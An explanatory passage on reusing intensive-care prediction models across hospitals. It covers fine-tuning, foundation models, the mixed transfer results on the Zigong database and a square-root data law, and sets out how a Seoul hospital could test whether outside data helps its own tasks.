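Fine-tuning is the neural-network version of refitting. A team trains a network on a large outside dataset, then continues training on local patients, updating either the whole network or only its last layer. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* trained networks on all the other databases and fine-tuned them on increasing numbers of Bern admissions. The fine-tuned networks beat those trained from scratch until the local data reached tens of thousands of admissions. The paper concludes that small and medium-sized studies should start from public data.

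In the paper's own results for the small Zigong database from China, however, most models predicted decompensation worse when trained on all the databases together than when trained only on Zigong's patients. Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.922 when trained only on Zigong's patients, 0.803 when trained on all the databases including Zigong, and 0.724 when Zigong was left out. One of the neural networks did better with the pooled data, and the scores varied widely between types of model, which suggests a small test set.

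Zigong's patients are closer to Seoul's sepsis cohort than Bern's are, because Zigong is an Asian hospital with infected patients. But its patients may not explain the result. Londschien and colleagues note that Zigong's records contain very few measurements of mean blood pressure, which a model trained elsewhere would rely on. Seoul's records may be more complete.

A foundation model extends pretraining to one large network that many hospitals can adapt to many tasks. Londschien and colleagues report that Burger and colleagues built one for intensive care in 2025, and that without any local data it performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. Londschien and colleagues got a similar result with much simpler boosted trees. Burger and colleagues also found a square-root law, in which quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

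Under the law, further gains require many more outside patients. If 400,000 outside patients are as useful as 3,000 local ones, matching 6,000 local patients would take 1.6 million. A hospital like Seoul's would need computing power and staff who can run it to fine-tune such a model, but it could refit boosted trees or recalibrate on an ordinary computer.

None of the nine databases comes from Korea, so nobody knows whether outside data would be as useful to the Seoul hospital as data from 100 of its own patients or from 10,000. The hospital can find out for its own tasks using the method of Londschien and colleagues. It can train local models on 100, 200 and 400 of its patients, test each on the rest, and see whether any of them matches the imported model's score with the patients available.
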